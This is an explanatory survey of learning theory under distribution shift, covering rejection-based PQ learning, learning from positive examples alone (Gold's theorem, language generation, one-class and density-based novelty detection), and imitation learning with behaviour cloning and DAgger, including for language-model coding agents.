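1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples. Under realizability, some hypothesis fits them all, so h makes no errors on them.
2. Start by accepting every input.
3. Among the hypotheses that agree with h on all the labelled examples, find the one that disagrees with h on the most new inputs that are still accepted. Call it c.
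4. If c and h disagree on at most a share ε of the new inputs, stop.
5. Otherwise, reject every possible input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 3.

An ordinary training procedure can carry out step 3. The algorithm builds a dataset with n + 1 copies of each labelled example, paired with h's answer, and one copy of each accepted new input, paired with the opposite answer. The hypothesis with the fewest errors on this dataset is c, because the repeated examples outweigh all the new inputs together.

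In the interval example with ε = 4%, suppose h labels every example and new input "no". The first c is an interval that covers the 60 numbers between 6 and 7. Rejectron rejects that interval, finds that the next-best c disagrees with h on only 4% of the new inputs, and stops.

The errors are few because Rejectron would not have stopped if h had accepted and mislabelled more than a fraction ε of the new inputs. The correct rule would have qualified as c, since it agrees with h on every labelled example and disagrees with it on exactly those inputs.

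Rejectron rejects few inputs from P because it never rejects a labelled example. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the new inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and the rejected region depends on only that many hypotheses. If a region this simple covered much of P, at least one of the n labelled examples would probably fall in it.

The number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. For intervals, d is 2, since no interval includes the outer two of three points and leaves out the middle one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Rejectron's error on Q is at most ε and its rejection rate on P is at most d/(nε). These two bounds are equal when ε = √(d/n).

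With the constants included, the guarantee is weak for moderate n. For intervals with 10,000 labelled examples, 10,000 new inputs and 99% confidence, it allows errors on 26% of Q and rejection of 13% of P. With a million of each, the figures are 3.1% and 1.5%. A neural network's VC dimension is usually at least on the order of its number of adjustable weights, so the formula gives no guarantee for a network with more weights than examples.

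No algorithm can do much better in general. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for every d there are hypotheses and distributions for which the expected sum of errors and rejections is at least a constant times √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled inputs. When P and Q are the same, ordinary learning has an error of about d/n, so making the error ten times smaller takes about ten times as many examples. Making the sum of errors and rejections ten times smaller in PQ learning takes about a hundred times as many.

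### Why the learner has to see the new inputs

If a system fixes its classifier and abstention rule in advance and accepts just one input that it misclassifies, anyone who finds that input can submit it repeatedly and get a wrong answer every time. Even a threshold chosen carefully on held-out examples has this weakness. The unanimity strategy avoids it only by never accepting an input it misclassifies, which in the second interval example meant abstaining on everything.

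Rejectron receives the whole batch of new inputs before it selects which to reject. If a repeated input makes up a large share of the batch and the classifier h is wrong about it, the correct rule disagrees with h on that whole share, so Rejectron cannot stop while it still accepts that input. The guarantee for a batch holds even against an opponent who knows the examples, the classifier and the algorithm and can replace any of the new inputs.

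The same thing can happen without an opponent. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a system trained on lung scans from before 2019. Each scan of a COVID patient might look normal by itself, but a cluster of similar scans is suspicious. But the system needs a batch, so it cannot protect the first answer if that answer is needed immediately. It can still be useful afterwards, for example in a daily check of images an online platform has already accepted.

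Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified algorithm related to Rejectron on handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters and prepared two sets of new inputs. Half of each set was ordinary lower-case letters. The rest of the first set came from a simulated attacker, who took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies, changing a single pixel slightly in each. The rest of the second set was capital letters.

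Their method trains another classifier to tell the training images from the new ones and rejects whatever is clearly new. With a suitable threshold, it rejected few ordinary letters and made few errors on the images it accepted in both tests. SelectiveNet, which learns when to abstain without seeing the new inputs, got 77% of its answers wrong in the test with copied images but only 0.8% wrong in the test with capitals. (The copies were only half of the first test and SelectiveNet abstained on 24%, so the 77% presumably covers the copies alone.)

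So the batch was essential against the attacker, but SelectiveNet handled the capitals without the batch. Near-identical copies are also very easy to tell from ordinary letters. The experiment did not test Rejectron's search for disagreeing hypotheses, which the guarantee depends on.

### When no hypothesis is exactly right

Rejectron's error guarantee requires the correct rule to be among the candidates for c. Goldwasser and colleagues also considered a weaker assumption, that some hypothesis is wrong on at most a share η of both P and Q. They proved that no learner can then guarantee that its error on Q and its rejection rate on P are both below √(η/8). When η is 2%, that limit is 5%. Rejectron's error and rejection rates are of order √η, which is close to the best possible dependence on η.

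Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, give the sharpest known bound of this kind. If the learner may reject a share r of P, its error on Q is at most

λ_Q + (λ_P + λ_best) ÷ r + ε

Here the hypothesis with the lowest total error on P and Q has error rate λ_P on P and λ_Q on Q, and λ_best is the lowest error rate any hypothesis achieves on P. If all three rates are 1% and r is 10%, the bound is 21% plus ε.

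η is divided by r because new inputs can be concentrated where the hypotheses are wrong. A learner that rejects at most 10% of P may have to accept regions that are ten times as common under Q. A mistake that affects 1% of P can then affect 10% of Q. Allowing more rejections reduces this effect, and the best compromise between r and η ÷ r is r = √η.

Without realizability, the guarantee is useful only if some hypothesis is almost perfect on both the training distribution and the test distribution Q. Nobody can check this on Q without labels. Random labelling mistakes do less damage, since a version of Rejectron still works if each label has a less than 50% chance of being wrong, provided it gets many more examples.

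If the only possible answers are "car" and "lorry", a bicycle has no correct answer, so it is outside the framework. Rejectron might reject a large group of bicycles, but only if some hypothesis that fits the examples disagrees with h about them. If the question is "car or not?", a bicycle has a correct answer, and realizability requires a hypothesis that gets it right.

### The cost in computing time

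Step 3 of Rejectron can be very slow. The artificial dataset is built to contradict h, so often no hypothesis fits all of it. Finding the hypothesis with the fewest errors on such data is called agnostic learning, and it can be computationally hard even for simple hypotheses.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, proved that PQ learning needs only something weaker, reliable agnostic learning, in which the learner has to avoid one kind of error almost completely. In one version, it must find a classifier that has almost no false positives and misses only slightly more positives than the best hypothesis with no false positives. The other version swaps the roles of "yes" and "no". A set of hypotheses has an efficient PQ learner exactly when it has efficient learners for both versions.

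The Slice-and-Dice algorithm first trains a classifier and separates the inputs it labels "yes" from those it labels "no". Within each group, it repeatedly trains a reliable learner to flag new inputs but almost no training inputs, and rejects the inputs that learner flags. This works because the correct rule is itself such a detector. Among inputs the classifier labels "no", the correct rule outputs "yes" exactly where the classifier is wrong, which is rare on the training distribution P.

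The separation is necessary. Suppose every hypothesis is a line through the origin, the training points are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the new points are at (0, 1) and (0, −1). No line through the origin has both training points on one side and both new points on the other. But if the classifier puts (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the same part, a line through the origin can separate them.

The equivalence also shows how hard PQ learning can be. An "and" rule, such as "feature 1 and not feature 4", is easy to learn when P and Q are the same. But an efficient PQ learner for such rules would give an efficient way to learn any moderately sized "or" of "and" rules, known as a DNF formula. In May 2026 Chandrasekaran and colleagues described this as a long-standing open problem that most researchers believe is intractable. PQ learning is easy for parity rules, which depend on whether the number of 1s among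 certain bits is odd. The learner answers only for inputs that are combinations of its examples, much as the road-cost learner did. No efficient agnostic learner for parity is known, so PQ learning is probably harder than ordinary learning and easier than agnostic learning.

### Iterative Chow Filtering

These hardness results apply when P can be anything. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, instead assumed that the training inputs follow a standard distribution, such as a Gaussian, and left Q unrestricted. For several basic kinds of rule, they gave the first PQ algorithms whose running time does not grow exponentially with d, the number of input features. These rules include half-spaces, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. When P is arbitrary, PQ learning of half-spaces is believed to take time exponential in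 √d.

The method uses "sandwiching" polynomials. For each possible rule f, which outputs 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", there must be two low-degree polynomials, one never above f and one never below it. The average squared gap between them must be small on P. For some kinds of rule, such as DNF formulas, the best known polynomials that sandwich f this closely have a very high degree, which makes the algorithm slow.

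Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed that a small average gap, rather than a small average squared gap, is enough. Their algorithm, Iterative Chow Filtering, takes a classifier f̂ already trained on P and decides which inputs to reject.

1. Among the inputs that f̂ labels "yes", look for a low-degree polynomial whose average size is small on the training inputs but whose average is large on the new inputs still accepted. Do the same among the inputs labelled "no".
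2. If there is no such polynomial, stop.
3. Otherwise, find a threshold above which the new inputs are at least R times as common as the training inputs.
4. Reject everything above that threshold and return to step 1.

Each round rejects at least R times as much of Q as of P, so the total rejected share of P is at most about 1/R. The name comes from the averages in step 1, which are related to quantities that C. K. Chow introduced in 1961. Chow also proposed the abstention rule.

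The filter limits errors because of the sandwiching polynomials. Where f̂ wrongly says "yes", f is 0, so the lower polynomial p is at most 0 and 1 − p is at least 1. The average of 1 − p over the inputs labelled "yes" is therefore an upper limit on the rate of wrong "yes" answers. This average is small on P if f̂ is accurate there, and the filter keeps it at most about R times larger on the accepted part of Q. The same argument with the upper polynomial covers wrong "no" answers. The algorithm doesn't need to find the two polynomials, as long as they exist.

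The table compares running times for fixed error and rejection rates, leaving out constants and smaller factors in the exponents. A polynomial threshold rule outputs "yes" when a polynomial of the features is positive.

| Kind of rule | Training inputs | Best earlier PQ algorithm | Iterative Chow Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial threshold, degree 2 | Uniform random bits | 2^d | polynomial in d |
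| Polynomial threshold, any fixed degree | Gaussian | exponential in a power of d | polynomial in d |
| Combination of a fixed number of half-spaces | Log-concave (a family that includes Gaussians) | none | polynomial in d |
| DNF formula of size s | Uniform random bits | d^√s | d^(log² s) |

For DNF formulas, this nearly matches what is known for ordinary learning with no shift. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in d can still be slow, because the exponent grows as the permitted error and rejection rates shrink.

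The new inputs can be anything, but the training inputs must follow a distribution for which sandwiching polynomials exist and on which low-degree polynomials rarely take values far above their average. Uniform random bits and Gaussians qualify, but photographs and text are not guaranteed to. Researchers don't yet know whether efficient PQ learning needs sandwiching polynomials.

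## Learning from positive examples alone

People who define a goal by examples often supply no examples of failure. For instance, someone might supply photographs of well-laid tables but none of badly laid ones. If a learner sees only positive examples (cases that meet the goal), the rule "accept everything" always fits them. Without the three "no" answers in the earlier number example, "any whole number" would fit 3, 5, 13 and 19 as well as "odd" does.

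### The tightest fit

A cautious learner can accept only cases that fall inside the smallest region of some chosen shape that contains all the examples. Slides from the University of Pennsylvania illustrate this with aliens learning what "medium build" means for men. Suppose the true rule is a rectangle covering heights from 165 to 185 cm and weights from 60 to 85 kg. The aliens see four men of medium build: 168 cm and 64 kg, 172 cm and 81 kg, 179 cm and 70 kg, and 183 cm and 76 kg. The smallest rectangle containing these examples runs from 168 to 183 cm and from 64 to 81 kg.

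This rectangle covers 51% of the true one, so it wrongly rejects some men, such as one of 166 cm and 70 kg. But it always lies inside the true rectangle, as the lecture notes for the University of Texas at Austin's *CS 395T Computational Learning Theory* (2005) point out, so it never accepts a wrong case, however strange the input.

More examples reduce wrongful rejections, provided the new right cases come from the same distribution as the examples. We can draw a strip along the inside of each of the true rectangle's four edges, just wide enough to hold 1.25% of the right cases. If every strip contains at least one example, the tightest rectangle around the examples leaves out at most 5% of the right cases. With 477 examples, the chance that any strip is empty is below 1%.

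El-Yaniv and Wiener's unanimity strategy would also answer "yes" only inside the tightest rectangle, since every rectangle that fits the examples contains that one. But with only positive examples it can never answer "no", because for any point, some rectangle that fits the examples is large enough to include it.

The guarantee fails if the true concept is not a rectangle. Suppose "medium build" means a weight in kilograms between the height in centimetres minus 105 and the height minus 95, for heights from 165 to 185 cm. The true region is then a slanted band with a third of the area of the smallest rectangle that contains it. With enough examples, the tightest rectangle around the examples covers nearly all of that larger rectangle and accepts a man of 185 cm and 62 kg. More examples make this worse, since they can only enlarge the learned rectangle. Testing on held-out men of medium build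 would not reveal the problem, because the rule accepts nearly all of them.

### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied whether a learner can work out a language from its sentences alone. A language here is any set of strings, so his analysis also applies to other kinds of rule. A teacher picks one language from a known family of candidates and shows its members one at a time, in any order, as long as every member eventually appears. After each example the learner names a candidate, and nobody tells it whether it is right. The learner identifies the language "in the limit" if, after some finite number of examples, it always names the correct candidate.

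Overgeneralization is dangerous when a learner sees only positive examples. Suppose the candidates are "n and above" for every integer n, plus "all integers". The teacher gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and at some point the learner settles on "all integers". The teacher can then keep counting up forever. In that case the correct answer is "0 and above", but every example also fits "all integers", so nothing ever corrects the learner.

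Avoiding broad guesses doesn't help either. Once the learner guesses "0 and above", the teacher shows −1 and continues with larger numbers until the learner guesses "−1 and above", then shows −2, and so on. If this continues forever, the teacher eventually shows every integer, so the correct answer is "all integers", but the learner never settles on it. If the learner instead never makes the next guess, the teacher never shows a smaller number, and the learner fails to identify the set being shown.

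Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, shows that the same argument works for any family that contains an endless chain of ever-larger languages and their union. Gold's theorem covers any family that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one. One such family is the regular languages, which a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. The theorem holds for every learner, whatever its biases or memory.

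In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that identification is possible exactly when every candidate has a finite set of members that no strictly smaller candidate contains in full. "7 and above" meets this condition because no smaller candidate contains 7. "All integers" fails it because any finite set of integers also fits "n and above", where n is the set's smallest member. Rectangles on a grid of whole numbers meet it because any rectangle that contains two opposite corners of another contains all of it.

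Labelled negatives change the result, because the learner can then go through a list of candidates and guess the first one that agrees with all the labels so far. The correct candidate has some finite place on the list, and a label eventually contradicts each wrong candidate before it.

Johnson warns against applying the theorem directly to children, because the theorem requires a learner to succeed under every order of examples, including orders no child would meet. The same caution applies to AI systems, but random examples don't remove the difficulty by themselves. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that a family that is impossible to identify in Gold's setting is still impossible to identify when the examples are drawn at random from an unknown distribution.

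### Generating valid cases without knowing the rule

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) keep Gold's setting but change the task. After some finite time, everything the learner outputs must be a member of the language that the teacher has not yet shown, but the learner does not have to name the language. They prove that one algorithm can do this for every countable family of infinite languages, meaning any family whose languages can be put in a numbered list.

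In the integer example this is easy. After seeing 7, 3 and 12, the learner can output 13, because every candidate that fits contains all the numbers from 3 upwards. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call the overlap of all the candidates that fit the closure of the examples. For rectangles, the closure is the tightest-fitting rectangle.

Sometimes the closure contains nothing new. Suppose each candidate is an endless sequence with equal steps, such as 10, 20, 30 and so on, plus a finite set of arbitrary extra numbers. Any examples seen so far could all be extras, so no new number is certain to be valid. The learner can still succeed by taking the two largest examples and adding their difference to the larger one. If the extras are 3 and 14 and the learner sees them first, it wrongly outputs 25, but it correctly outputs 40 after 20 and 30 appear. Once the teacher has shown all the extras and a few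 numbers larger than any of them, every output is valid.

The general algorithm works through a numbered list of candidates.

1. At step t, take the first t candidates and discard any that lack one of the examples.
2. Call a remaining candidate "critical" if every remaining candidate before it on the list contains it.
3. Output a new member of the last critical candidate.

Each critical candidate is a subset of the one before it. The correct language eventually becomes critical and remains critical, because any earlier candidate that doesn't contain all of it is eventually ruled out by an example that candidate lacks. From then on, the last critical candidate is either the correct language or a subset of it, so everything the learner outputs is valid.

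This proof assumes that the correct language is on the list (realizability), that the teacher shows every member without errors, and that there is a way to tell whether any given string belongs to any given candidate. The learner never finds out when its mistakes have stopped. For a finite family, there is a limit, fixed in advance, on how many examples the learner needs before they stop, but for an infinite family there may be none.

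### What the generator leaves out

The algorithm produces valid outputs by moving to narrower and narrower candidate languages. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* that if the correct language is all the positive whole numbers, a generator that outputs only new powers of 10 will always produce valid outputs. Breadth is how much of the correct language a generator covers.

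Full breadth means that the generator can eventually produce every unseen member and nothing else. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, prove that this is possible exactly when the family is identifiable in Gold's sense. Letting the generator miss finitely many members makes the task easier, but it remains impossible for the regular languages and in the integer example. If the correct answer in that example is "all integers", a safe generator never goes below the smallest number shown, so it always leaves out infinitely many members.

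A more forgiving measure counts everything the generator ever outputs. With the members of the correct language listed in some order, it is the share of the first n that the generator produces before the teacher shows them, as n grows. Kleinberg and Wei (2026) report in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* that a generator can always guarantee a share of one half, which they had proved earlier. No deterministic generator can guarantee more, because the teacher can always show about half the members first. Cai and colleagues show that a randomised generator can reach 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, if the teacher fixes the order of its examples without seeing the generator's outputs.

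A generator that covers half of a language overall can still leave large gaps. Kleinberg and Wei therefore also require good coverage in every sufficiently large region, but for some families of languages the best possible guarantee is then zero. When the strings have positions in two or more dimensions, achieving the best guarantee for one possible language may require a worse guarantee for another.

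### Detecting invalid outputs

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a detector can use positive examples to check someone else's generator. The detector sees members of the correct language and can test whether the generator can produce any given string. It must eventually settle on the correct answer to whether all the generator's possible outputs are valid, and never change it afterward.

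A detector that can tell from positive examples whether a generator's outputs are all valid provably exists exactly when the family of possible answers is identifiable from such examples. When the examples so far are 0, 1 and 2, the outputs of a generator that can produce every integer are all valid if the correct answer is "all integers", but not if it is "0 and above". Gold's learner cannot settle which answer is correct, but a learner with a working detector could. It could treat each candidate that fits the examples as a generator, run the detector on it, and name the first one that passes.

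If every possible string eventually appears with a correct label, detection works for every countable family. The detector reports a problem once it finds a string that the generator can produce but that is labelled invalid, and any such string will eventually appear.

Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training language models on human feedback. The support is loose because people label only a tiny share of possible outputs and sometimes mislabel them. The negative result means that a learner can reach the point where all its outputs are valid even though no detector trained on the same examples could reliably confirm it. It doesn't rule out detectors that are usually right.

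### One-class classifiers

In practice, engineers draw a boundary around the positive examples and reject whatever falls outside. The tightest rectangle is a poor choice for this because a single mislabelled example can stretch it a long way. The one-class support vector machine, which Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues described in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (2001), can leave some examples out. It chooses weights w and a threshold ρ to minimise

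½‖w‖² − ρ + (1 ÷ νn) Σ_i ξ_i

Here n is the number of examples and ξ_i is the amount by which example i's score, w·φ(x_i), falls short of ρ. The features φ come from a kernel, a formula for how similar two inputs are. The system accepts a new input if its score is at least ρ.

The outlier parameter ν, between 0 and 1, is the maximum share of training examples that can fall outside the boundary. With 1,000 examples and ν = 0.05, the boundary excludes at most 50. Like a threshold set on held-out examples, ν does not limit how many wrong cases the system accepts.

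The user also has to choose the width of the kernel. If the kernel is very narrow, the system accepts only a small separate region around each example, and the user can detect this because the system would reject held-out positive examples. If it is very wide, the system accepts a single large region, and the user can't tell from held-out positive examples whether that region includes wrong cases.

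Deep SVDD, from *Deep One-Class Classification* by Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), also learns the features. It trains a neural network φ to map the examples close to a fixed centre c, by minimising the average of ‖φ(x_i) − c‖² plus a penalty on large weights. The novelty score of a new input x is the distance between φ(x) and c.

The network could minimise that distance by mapping every input to c, but it would then accept everything. Ruff and colleagues therefore remove the network's bias terms, constants that would let it give the same output for every input, and choose a centre that it can't output by setting all its weights to zero. These restrictions block the most obvious ways to map everything to c, but they don't specify which differences between inputs matter. When the researchers trained the network on one CIFAR-10 class at a time and tested it against the other nine,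 the average AUROC was only about 0.65.

### When unfamiliar images look more likely

Another approach is to train a generative model that assigns a probability density to every image, then reject images with low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a model on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, and it gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's test images.

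Part of the explanation is that the densest point of a distribution can look unlike anything drawn from it. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a model treats these as independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. An image of all zeros then has a density about e^1536 times that of a typical draw, yet the model would almost never generate one. Images with the same mean but half the variance have densities about e^768 times that of a typical draw. Nalisnick and colleagues note that the house-number pictures have a similar mean to the CIFAR-10 photographs but a lower variance.

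Later work identified other causes. *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) found that simple images, which compress well, tend to get high densities, and adjusted the score for complexity. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) found that normalizing flows, one family of these models, mostly learn relationships between neighbouring pixels, which also apply to images of quite different things.

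Even a perfect density model would not solve the problem, as Le Lan and Dinh argued in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2020), because density depends on how the input is recorded. If x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, then 0.1 and 0.9 have the same density. If we record x² instead, the same two inputs become 0.01 and 0.81, and the first has nine times the density of the second.

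### Comparing with a natural distribution

Jessica Taylor's *Learning a concept using only positive examples* compares two distributions instead of judging each case by its density. For instance, a machine that builds burritos atom by atom might learn a "natural" distribution b from example burritos but be able to make only some of the burritos that b allows. Restricting b to the burritos it can make could be disastrous if all of those contain something dangerous.

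Taylor measures this risk in "bits of unnaturalness". If the machine draws its burritos from a distribution f, the number of bits is

N = log₂ max_x (f(x) ÷ b(x))

No burrito is then more than 2^N times as likely under f as under b. If harm is measured as a non-negative number, the expected harm under f is therefore at most 2^N times the expected harm under b. For example, if the machine can make one in 1,024 natural burritos and samples from those in proportion to b, N is 10. A danger present in one in a billion natural burritos is then present in at most about one in a million of the machine's. Unlike a density, the ratio of f to b doesn't depend on how the input is represented.

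A commenter on the proposal suggests favouring burritos that take little information to describe if good recipes are already known. The reply is that this would favour small, cold, crystalline burritos, much as density models assign high probability to smooth images.

The bound is only as good as the learned distribution b, and Taylor lists further problems. Any new way of making burritos produces ones that older methods would rarely have made, so a strict limit could prevent the system from acting. Small deviations also add up. If each burrito has one bit of unnaturalness, a batch of 30 independent ones can have 30 bits, and the bound for the batch is then a factor of about a billion. The same tension between safety and usefulness arises for an optimizer with a conservative goal.

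### A few examples of failure

Even a few negative examples can help. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, trained ordinary classifiers to separate images of one class from 64 random photographs. On an ImageNet benchmark, these classifiers outperformed the best existing methods for detecting unfamiliar images.

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) studied the case where failures are scarce and acceptable cases plentiful. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to recognise spam and dishonest answers, which they call "positive" cases. They asked whether a probe trained on only a few bad cases does better with many good cases or with an equal number. The table gives the five best probes' average gain in AUROC from using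 all the available good cases (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty).

| Task | 1 to 10 bad cases | 50 to 150 bad cases |
|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | 0.000 |
| Dishonest answers | +0.055 | +0.007 |

Extra good cases helped when bad ones were very scarce, but the gain almost disappeared once there were 50 or more bad cases. Adding spam written by another language model also helped. Doubling the number of spam examples this way helped about as much as doubling it with real spam, but increasing it to 10 or 20 times the original number reduced performance, apparently because the probes began to learn the model's writing style.

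The benefit of extra good cases did not clearly carry over to unfamiliar inputs. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email probes on text messages. With 1 to 10 spam examples, the extra good cases raised AUROC by only 0.012, and the probes caught 3 percentage points less of the spam at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With 50 to 150 spam examples, both measures got worse. The probes learned from the extra emails what ordinary email looks like, which may help little in recognising an ordinary text message.

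## Demonstrations and the situations they do not cover

Demonstrations are usually positive examples. Recordings of a good driver show how to stay in the lane, but rarely how to get back into it from the verge, because good drivers seldom end up there. A system that learns from these recordings will sometimes drift out of the lane and have to act in a situation that none of its examples cover.

### Behaviour cloning

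Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to learn from demonstrations. It treats every recorded moment as a labelled example, with the situation as the input and the expert's action as the label. It then trains a policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) to predict the expert's action in each situation.

A classifier that mislabels one photograph doesn't change the next one, but a policy's mistakes affect the situations it faces later, because each action helps determine the next situation. The demonstrations come from situations the expert reached, while the imitator has to act in situations it reached itself, so it creates its own distribution shift. Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, give the example of a racing game, where a policy trained on expert laps may not act correctly after a spin because the expert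 laps contained no spins.

Suppose an imitator has a 0.001 chance of making an error at each step, a task lasts 100 steps, and every step spent doing the wrong thing costs 1. If the imitator corrects each error at once, the expected cost is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. If it never recovers, it pays for the step with the error and for every step after it. The expected cost is then the sum, over all steps, of the probability that it has already made an error:

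Σ_{t=1}^{100} (1 − 0.999ᵗ) ≈ 4.9

This is almost 50 times as much. Doubling the task to 200 steps doubles the first figure, to 0.2, but nearly quadruples the second, to 18.8. As long as errors are rare, the figure without recovery grows with the square of the number of steps. Researchers call this compounding error, and for years they regarded quadratic growth as a basic weakness of behaviour cloning.

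### DAgger

Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, in 2011. It collects examples from the situations the imitator gets into.

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the task with the expert and the policy sharing control. At each step, the expert acts with probability β, and otherwise the policy acts.
3. In every situation that comes up, record what the expert would do, even if the policy was in control.
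4. Add these records to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Reduce β and return to step 2.

If the policy drifts towards the verge, the expert labels that moment "steer back", so the next policy is trained on an example of recovery. As β falls towards zero, more of the examples come from situations that the policy reaches by itself.

DAgger helps only if recovery is possible. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe this with a recoverability parameter μ, the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose a task has H steps that each cost at most 1, the learner has n recorded runs, and Π is its set of candidate policies. Leaving out constants, the standard upper bounds on expected cost are

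Behaviour cloning: H² log|Π| ÷ n

DAgger: μH log|Π| ÷ n

If a car that drifts onto the roadside can steer back, μ is small and DAgger's bound grows in proportion to H. If the first error sends the car over a cliff, even the expert cannot recover, so μ can be as large as H, which makes the two bounds equal.

### Is quadratic growth inevitable?

Foster and colleagues showed that the quadratic bound depends on how the learner measures its mistakes in training. The standard analysis uses the share of steps on which the policy and the expert choose different actions. Foster and colleagues instead analysed the log loss, which adds up −log of the probability that the policy gives to each of the expert's actions. Over a whole demonstration, this sum equals −log of the probability that the policy would have copied every action in it. Training on the log loss therefore limits the chance p that the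 policy departs from the expert at least once in a run.

The loss in a run cannot exceed H, so the expected loss is at most pH. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, p shrinks in proportion to log|Π| ÷ n, however long the task is. The expected loss then grows at most linearly with H, even if recovery is impossible. If the demonstrations bring p down to 1%, the expected loss is at most 1 over 100 steps and 2 over 200. The earlier calculation instead kept the error rate per step fixed, so the chance of at least one error rose from 9.5% to 18% when the task doubled in length.

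The result assumes realizability, meaning that the expert's own policy is among the candidates, and that the imitator uses one policy throughout the task. If the imitator learns a separate policy for each step, the quadratic growth returns. If the expert acts partly at random, quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case. Foster and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the candidate policies, consulting the expert during training cannot improve on the log loss in the worst case. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the imitator's shortfall, measured as a share of the possible reward.

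This theorem limits how often an imitator reaches unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't help an imitator that is already in one. Foster and colleagues themselves expect methods like DAgger to have practical advantages that existing theoretical assumptions are too coarse to capture.

### Small errors in continuous control

An imitator can often copy a board-game move exactly, but its steering angle will nearly always be slightly wrong because an angle can take any value in a range. Max Simchowitz and colleagues proved in 2025 that such errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert recovers easily from small disturbances. If each step multiplied a deviation by 1.1, an error of one millimetre would grow to almost 14 metres in 100 steps.

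Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that two common practices can prevent this without repeatedly querying the expert. In action chunking, the policy chooses a sequence of actions at once and carries it out without checking the situation in between. This can help because a slightly inaccurate policy can amplify its own deviations when it reacts to them at every step. If the physical system is stable by itself, a long enough chunk gives the effects of small disturbances time to fade. Many robot arms are stable in this way because a built-in controller keeps pulling the arm towards its target position.

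For systems without this stability, Simchowitz and colleagues showed that no learning algorithm can always avoid exponential growth in error if it sees only ordinary demonstrations. The remedy is noise injection, which adds small random disturbances to the expert's actions during recording so that the demonstrations include the expert's corrections. In a simulation of a running robot, Zhang and colleagues found that large enough disturbances worked about as well as DAgger and similar methods. But the extra examples lie close to the expert's usual path, so they would not cover a situation such as a car that has spun right round.

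### DAgger for language-model agents

Language-model agents can make compounding errors too. If a coding agent opens the wrong file early, much of what it reads afterwards will differ from what a competent agent would have read. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied DAgger to agents that fix reported bugs in real software. Their expert is a larger language model, so labelling every situation takes only computing time. The expert controls most of the turns at first and fewer as training goes on.

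Two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, were trained on 2,338 tasks. The table shows the share of 466 other tasks, from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, that each model solved.

| Training | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Behaviour cloning on the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Student works alone and learns to match the teacher's probabilities | 23.4% | 26.2% |
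| Student starts each task and the teacher finishes it | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

With the smaller model, DAgger led the best method that doesn't share control by 18 tasks. A gap that size could be due to luck, but DAgger came first with both models.

Li and colleagues also measured how much the smaller student model's choices diverged from the teacher's in situations the student had reached by itself. With behaviour cloning, the divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. This is more direct evidence that the teacher's runs left out situations the student needed to learn about.

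Behaviour cloning of language models already uses the log loss, but Foster and colleagues' theorem still leaves room for improvement. The theorem is about the worst case and assumes that the learner can copy the expert exactly. A model with 4 billion parameters probably can't copy a teacher with 30 billion exactly, so it benefits from examples of what to do after its own mistakes.

### When to hand control to an expert

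DAgger is harder on human experts. In a racing game, the player would have to keep steering a car that responds to their steering only some of the time, even while the policy is driving well. Several later methods let the policy drive alone until some measure crosses a threshold, then give the expert full control. They record the expert's actions only while the expert is in control.

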